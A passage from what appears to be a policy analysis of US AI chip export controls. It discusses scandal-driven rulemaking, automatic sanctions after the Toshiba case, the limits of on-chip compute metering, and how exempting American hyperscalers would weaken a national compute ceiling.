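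Public anger over a scandal can make inaction riskier for officials than a fight with industry. The *Wall Street Journal* called the November rule "long-awaited" and a sign of how the Jensen Huang affair was influencing policy, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). If the rule was long-awaited, the scandal probably sped up work officials had already begun. The opportunity may also be brief, so officials who want to use a scandal need a penalty ready before it happens. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reports that around the time of the rule's release, President Trump said bringing Huang back to Nvidia "isn't a bad idea". Anger at Toshiba had largely faded within ten months.

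Congress tried automatic penalties after the Toshiba case. Under the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations*, the president "shall apply sanctions" for two to five years to later offenders, subject to some exceptions. But the president must first determine that the violation took place and that it substantially improved Soviet-bloc capabilities in submarine warfare, missiles or other critical technologies. A president who didn't want to punish an ally could avoid making that determination.

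A ceiling on AI could leave less room for lobbying over enforcement if exceeding a numerical limit triggered the penalty automatically. Licences might stop when delivery records showed a site above the limit, and resume once inspectors confirmed it was back below. Counting deliveries is feasible, but measuring what the chips are doing is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that on-chip metering and hardware-based enforcement do not yet exist at the standard that international proposals would need. Automatic penalties would also move some of the lobbying to an earlier stage, because companies would try to get a presidential waiver into the law before it passed.

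Exempting US companies from limits on AI chip sales removes the best-connected opponents of those limits. The exemption in the November rule gave hyperscalers less reason to fight its five-country licence requirement. A ceiling on chip sales with a similar exemption would be easier to pass and to enforce against everyone else.

Exempting American companies would weaken a ceiling on computing power much more than it would weaken controls on diversion. An American owner is easier to hold responsible if chips reach China, but American ownership doesn't reduce a danger that comes from the amount of computing power. Suppose a country's data centres hold the equivalent of two million H100s and American companies own 1.5 million of them. A national ceiling that exempted those companies would cover only a quarter of the computing power. Local developers could then rent from the hyperscalers the computing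 power they were forbidden to build, and the hyperscalers could keep expanding to serve them.

The partner government would be asking its own companies to accept a limit that didn't apply to their American competitors. Anwar has said that Malaysia won't accept restrictions on other foreign companies merely because it accepts them for American ones. If China were part of the agreement, it could demand an equivalent exemption for Chinese companies.
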